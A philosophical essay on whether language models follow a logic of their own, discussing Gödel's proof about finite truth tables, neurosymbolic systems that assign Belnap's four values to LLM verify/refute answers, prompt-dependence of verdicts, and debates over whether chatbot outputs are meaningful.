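The intuitionist's verdicts in the table depend on what she can prove. Kurt Gödel showed in 1932 that no truth table with a finite number of values can define her logic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turn to Heyting's Formalized Logic and Arithmetic*, Oskar Becker had conjectured this in 1927, though Gödel apparently didn't know that.

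Suppose someone proposes a table with two values. Take three unrelated statements and form the compound

(if A then B) or (if A then C) or (if B then C).

With only two values, at least two of the statements must have the same value. Suppose A and C do. Then "if A then C" has the same value as "if A then A". Intuitionists accept "if A then A" and any "or" statement that contains it, so a table that fits their logic must give the whole compound an accepted value. The same reasoning works whichever two statements share a value, so the table makes the compound a law.

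But the compound isn't a law for an intuitionist, who accepts an "or" statement as a law only if one of its parts is a law. None of these three parts is, because the statements are unrelated, so the two-valued table is wrong. The same proof works for a table with *n* values, using *n* + 1 statements and a longer "or" statement that covers every pair.

One can still describe intuitionistic logic by giving each statement a richer value, such as the set of stages of research at which a proof of it is available. Assent, dissent and suspension capture too little of that value, so an intuitionist's verdicts do not fit Quine's table for "not".

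### Giving a model a logic

Some researchers supply a logic instead of asking which one a model follows. In *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (2026, extending a 2025 paper), Allen, Chhikara and colleagues ask a model only about simple statements, and a program applies the logic to the model's answers to evaluate compound statements.

The program asks the model separately whether it can verify each statement and whether it can refute it. It repeats each question several times and stores the majority answer so that it can't change later. The two stored answers give one of Belnap's four values: true if the model can only verify the statement, false if it can only refute it, both if it can do both, and neither if it can do neither. For instance, the model could neither verify nor refute the claim that America was discovered in 1492, since people disagree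 about who discovered America.

The program then works out the answers for compound statements. It counts "A and B" as verified if both parts are verified, and as refuted if either part is. The full logic, a version of Richard Angell's logic of analytic containment, also lets either answer be undefined, and an undefined answer for one part makes the compound's answer undefined, as in weak Kleene logic. But the models never gave an undefined answer in 14,400 calls, so on those data the rules for "not", "and" and "or" reduce to Belnap's.

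Allen and colleagues tested the two questions on 400 question-and-answer pairs from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 400 from SimpleQA, a set of short factual ones. Half the proposed answers were right. The larger models were Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the smaller ones came from the same three families. For comparison, the models also judged each pair simply true or false. The scores are Macro-F1, and the two-question method is scored only on pairs where it gave a definite value.

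| Test and models | Score, one question | Score, two questions | Definite value | Both verified and refuted | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, larger | 63.3 | 69.9 | 59% | 30% | 11% |
| GPQA, smaller | 55.9 | 60.8 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| SimpleQA, larger | 65.7 | 73.6 | 58% | 31% | 11% |
| SimpleQA, smaller | 57.0 | 62.4 | 50% | 30% | 20% |

The method gains about 6 points on average, but it leaves out nearly half of the pairs. The comparison is also uneven, because a judge who answered one question would probably improve too if she could skip the pairs she was least sure of.

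Models both verified and refuted about 30% of the statements. Allen and colleagues interpret these cases as contradictions in a model's knowledge that no rewording could resolve. The differences between model families make this doubtful. In one SimpleQA comparison, the GPT models both verified and refuted 59.0% of statements and did neither for about 0.1%, while the Claude models did both for 19.6% and neither for 30.4%. The GPT models' knowledge is unlikely to be three times as contradictory. These models may instead be more willing to report success at whatever task the prompt sets, whether verifying or refuting.

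The totals also suggest that the two answers are only loosely related. On SimpleQA, the smaller models said yes to exactly one of the two questions, as they should, for 50% of statements. Given how often these models verified and refuted statements overall, the expected figure would also be 50% if the two answers were independent. For the larger models, the actual figure was 58% and the expected figure was 49%. The relation is probably stronger within each model than these combined figures show, because some models tend to say yes to both questions and others to neither. Even so, "verified" and "refuted" behave much less like opposites here than assent and dissent do in Quine's table.

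In a demonstration, Allen and colleagues gave their program 28 general rules about medicines and 200 facts, such as that Valium is a benzodiazepine. The program inferred 712 more statements from these and asked GPT-4o about each one. It found 92 contradictions, including inferences that 25 opioids and 11 benzodiazepines are non-addictive and that 11 beta-blockers are safe for people with asthma. GPT-4o could neither verify nor refute the claim that aspirin is safe for the heart, which is reasonable because aspirin protects some people and causes bleeding in others.

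These contradictions are between GPT-4o and the rules, some of which the researchers had deliberately made false, so they don't show that GPT-4o contradicted itself. A much simpler program could also have listed the disagreements, but the paraconsistent logic allowed this one to keep reasoning about the other medicines. Classical logic would have let it infer from a single contradiction that any medicine was safe.

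The example gives no evidence about the model's own logic either, because GPT-4o never judged a compound statement. Allen and colleagues prove that their system is sound and complete, meaning that it proves all the valid arguments of the logic and no others. The proof requires only that each simple statement has a fixed value, so it would hold even if the stored answers were random.

*Few-shot Policy (de)composition in Conversational Question Answering* (Erwin, Axelrod and colleagues, 2025) similarly supplies strong Kleene logic, in a system that tells people whether a government policy applies to them. A language model splits the policy into yes-or-no questions and joins them into a formula with "and", "or" and "not". A second model looks for the answers in the user's description, and the system combines those answers using the strong Kleene truth tables. If the result is "maybe", the system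 asks the user a follow-up question.

The choice of logic has practical effects. Suppose a benefit is open to people who are over 65 and rent their home, or who are over 65 and don't rent it. A 70-year-old qualifies whether or not she rents. But if the system has no record of which applies, both halves of the formula come out as "maybe", and so does the whole. The system would then ask whether she rents, even though the answer makes no difference.

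### Many logics fit the same record

Several logics might fit a model's verdicts even when no program imposes the tables. With three verdicts and two components, a single connective has 3⁹ = 19,683 possible tables, or 729 if the order of the components makes no difference. Clean data for all nine rows would identify one table but not which values are accepted, and the model might still depart from that table on longer compounds.

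Gödel proved that no finite truth table fits the whole of intuitionistic logic. But for any finite list of formulas, some finite table agrees with intuitionistic logic about which of them are laws, so no experiment with a limited number of formulas could rule out every finite table.

Scientists face the same problem with any theory, since infinitely many curves pass through any set of points. They prefer simple theories and test rival ones where their predictions differ. A tester can likewise choose one of the logics in advance, use it to predict the model's verdicts on compounds she hasn't yet tried, and check the predictions. If one of the 19,683 possible tables correctly predicts a hundred new compounds, she can have some confidence in it. To distinguish logics that share the same tables, she can ask the model about arguments as well as statements. If she still can't choose between strong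 Kleene logic and the Logic of Paradox, she can attribute to the model only the inferences that are valid in both. Marcos and colleagues describe this common part as a logic in its own right.

### When the pattern changes with the topic or the prompt

The harder problem may be that the model's verdicts don't form a single pattern. In Allen and colleagues' SimpleQA results, models both verified and refuted 63.6% of the statements about video games but only 35.7% of those about history. The prompt can also change the pattern when the statements stay the same. Nakshbandi and colleagues gave a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model four prompts for their statements about mixed groups. Depending on the prompt, the model called both the positive and the negated statement false in 25% to 78% of scenarios. Under one prompt, it instead most often called the positive statement true, in 43% of scenarios.

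Models' judgments of "if" statements are similarly unstable. *If Probable, Then Acceptable?* (2025) had small and large versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 judge whether statements of the form "If A, then B" were acceptable. As with people, the models' judgments depended on how probable B was given A and on whether A was a reason to expect B. But the size of these effects varied with the model's family, its size and the prompt, and the judgments varied more than people's do.

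There can be good reasons to use different logics for different topics. A person might reason classically about trains and intuitionistically about infinite sets, or allow truth-value gaps for "tall" but not for "even". If a model's pattern of verdicts changed in such an orderly way, one could describe it as following different logics for different subjects. But video games and history give no obvious reason to treat "not" differently, and a difference in what the models know about them seems a better explanation.

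Variation between prompts is more damaging, because the wording of the instructions shouldn't affect whether "A or not A" is a law. A tester can respond by attributing the logic only to the model under a particular prompt. This is a reasonable way to report an experiment, but it greatly weakens the claim, because if every prompt requires its own logic, the logic that fits one prompt can't predict the model's verdicts under another.

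### Mistakes in applying a logic

A model might follow classical logic and still often make mistakes. Linguists draw a similar distinction, made famous by Noam Chomsky, between what speakers know of their language (competence) and what they actually say (performance). Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, give examples of people saying "tennis bat" for "tennis racket" and "fig beet" for "big feet". We assume that someone who says "fig beet" still knows the usual word for feet.

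Many of the errors in the published experiments look like slips of this kind, including those that double negation produced and the fallacies that disappeared when Richardson and colleagues reversed the premises. A gap may also be a slip. Doctors monitor the effects of the drug warfarin with blood tests, but Allen and colleagues suggest that a model may fail to verify or refute "Monitored(warfarin)" because the notation doesn't lead the model to use what it has learned about the drug.

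If a tester can dismiss any verdict that contradicts her theory as a slip, she can claim that any model follows classical logic, or that any model follows the Logic of Paradox. She therefore needs evidence of slips that doesn't depend on the verdicts they are meant to explain. Slips should become more common as compounds get longer, change when the question is repeated or reworded, and become rarer when the model has more room to reason. A verdict that stays the same under all these changes, and fits the model's verdicts on related statements, is better evidence of a rule.

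However, more reasoning doesn't always help, as GPT-5.4's wrong answers of "Cannot be determined" showed. A tester also can't rely on a model's corrections as much as on a person's. People usually take back a slip when they notice it, and we treat the correction as showing what they meant, but models often take back correct answers too.

### A model with no logic of its own

The distinction between competence and performance assumes that a model has some underlying competence. A model's training text includes classical mathematics, papers by intuitionists, and ordinary conversation in which "yes and no" is an acceptable answer. If a user asks it to reason as an intuitionist, it can try to, and it can try to follow Priest's logic in the next conversation. One might conclude that it is only playing these roles and has no logic of its own.

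But a model still gives verdicts when it has no special instructions, just as an actor still has beliefs when he is off the stage. If those verdicts follow a stable pattern, we can call the pattern the model's default logic without claiming that the logic is stored inside the model. This modest sense of "having a logic" may be the only one that verdicts can support.

More radically, the model's words might look like ours but not express anything we could say. Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, illustrate this with an AI system that draws maps and can improve its own methods. Its maps might come to combine space, time and politics in ways that no human could read. They argue that a language model could similarly use English sentences to express contents with no truth conditions, such as complicated constraints on probabilities. If it did, a truth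 table would not give the meaning of its "or".

They also doubt that a linguist like Quine's could always find a translation. The speakers might sort objects into categories that match none of the linguist's, even if the linguist recognises that they are sorting. Or the linguist might be unable to begin, because some versions of the method depend on the speaker's beliefs and desires, and an AI system may have neither.

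The second doubt applies less to verdict tables than to translation in general, since filling in a table requires only assent, dissent and suspension. The first is harder to answer, because statements with strange contents could still receive familiar verdicts in every case we tested. But Morton's comparison of the two communities applies here too, and we have little reason to believe that a model's "or" means something else as long as its everyday use of the word matches ours.

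### Whether the answers mean anything

Some philosophers argue that a model's "yes" isn't a verdict at all, because its outputs have no meaning. Stone and Stojnić set out the problem as three claims that can't all be true:

1. What chatbots write is meaningful.
2. Writing is meaningful only if it comes from an intention to communicate.
3. Chatbots have no such intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, keep the second and third claims and give up the first. Suppose Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window", where "bat" could mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment. They argue that what she said depends on which she meant, even if everyone else takes her the other way. Intentions also decide which language someone is speaking. "There is something in the boot" is about a car in British English and about footwear in Canadian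 English.

The intentions they have in mind needn't be conscious. It is enough that Sita's thought about the animal causes her to say "bat". But they think a language model lacks even unconscious intentions of this kind. Its training rewards it for predicting tokens, and a network of the same design can process proteins or brain scans instead of text. They argue that nothing in it represents the tokens as words with meanings.

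This would be a problem for verdict tables. "It is a bat and it is not a bat" is consistent if "bat" changes meaning halfway through. If nothing determines which meaning "bat" has for a model, then there is no fact about whether the model contradicts itself by accepting the sentence.

One reply is that a model can borrow the meanings of words from the people who wrote its training text. Someone who has read a single false sentence about the mathematician Peano can still use his name to talk about him. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer with Saul Kripke's point that to borrow a word's meaning, you must intend to use the word as others do. If you hear the name "Napoleon" and give it to your pet aardvark, you are no longer using it to talk about the emperor. Hattiangadi and Schoubye see no reason to think that a model has the required intention.

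Stone and Stojnić instead reject the second claim, arguing that even human words don't need a matching intention. Suppose a doctor means to remind his child about school but accidentally texts a nurse, "Don't forget the test at 4pm," and the nurse carries out a medical test. The doctor didn't intend this, but the nurse can fairly say that she followed his instructions. Similarly, a person who says "bat" when she meant to say "racket" has still said "bat".

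On their view, a word's identity comes from the process that selects it and the history connecting that process to earlier uses of the word. They think that language models have the right kind of processes. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that a model represents "bat" by the same list of numbers whichever meaning is intended. That is true when the word enters the network, but later layers adjust the numbers to fit the context. Stone and Stojnić describe how training separates the "racket" that occurs near "tennis" and "serve" from the one that means a noise. This weakens the argument from ambiguity, but it doesn't answer Hattiangadi and Schoubye's more general argument that one could interpret any set of such numbers in endless ways. However, one could raise the same difficulty about the activity of neurons.

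Stone and Stojnić call meaning "a low bar". They don't claim that a model believes what it writes, or means anything by it. The third option is that chatbots have intentions. Stone and Stojnić report that Cappelen and Dever defend this option in a later book, where they treat ChatGPT as a full linguistic agent with beliefs and desires.

For a study of verdicts, it is enough that a model's sentences have their ordinary English meanings. "An albatross is an organism" and "An albatross is not an organism" then contradict each other, whether or not the model believes either one. If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, the two outputs are strings that only look contradictory, and no logic could be the logic of the model's "not". But they accept that people can learn truths from such strings by reading them as English. A tester could still count how often someone who read them that way would end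 up with contradictory beliefs.
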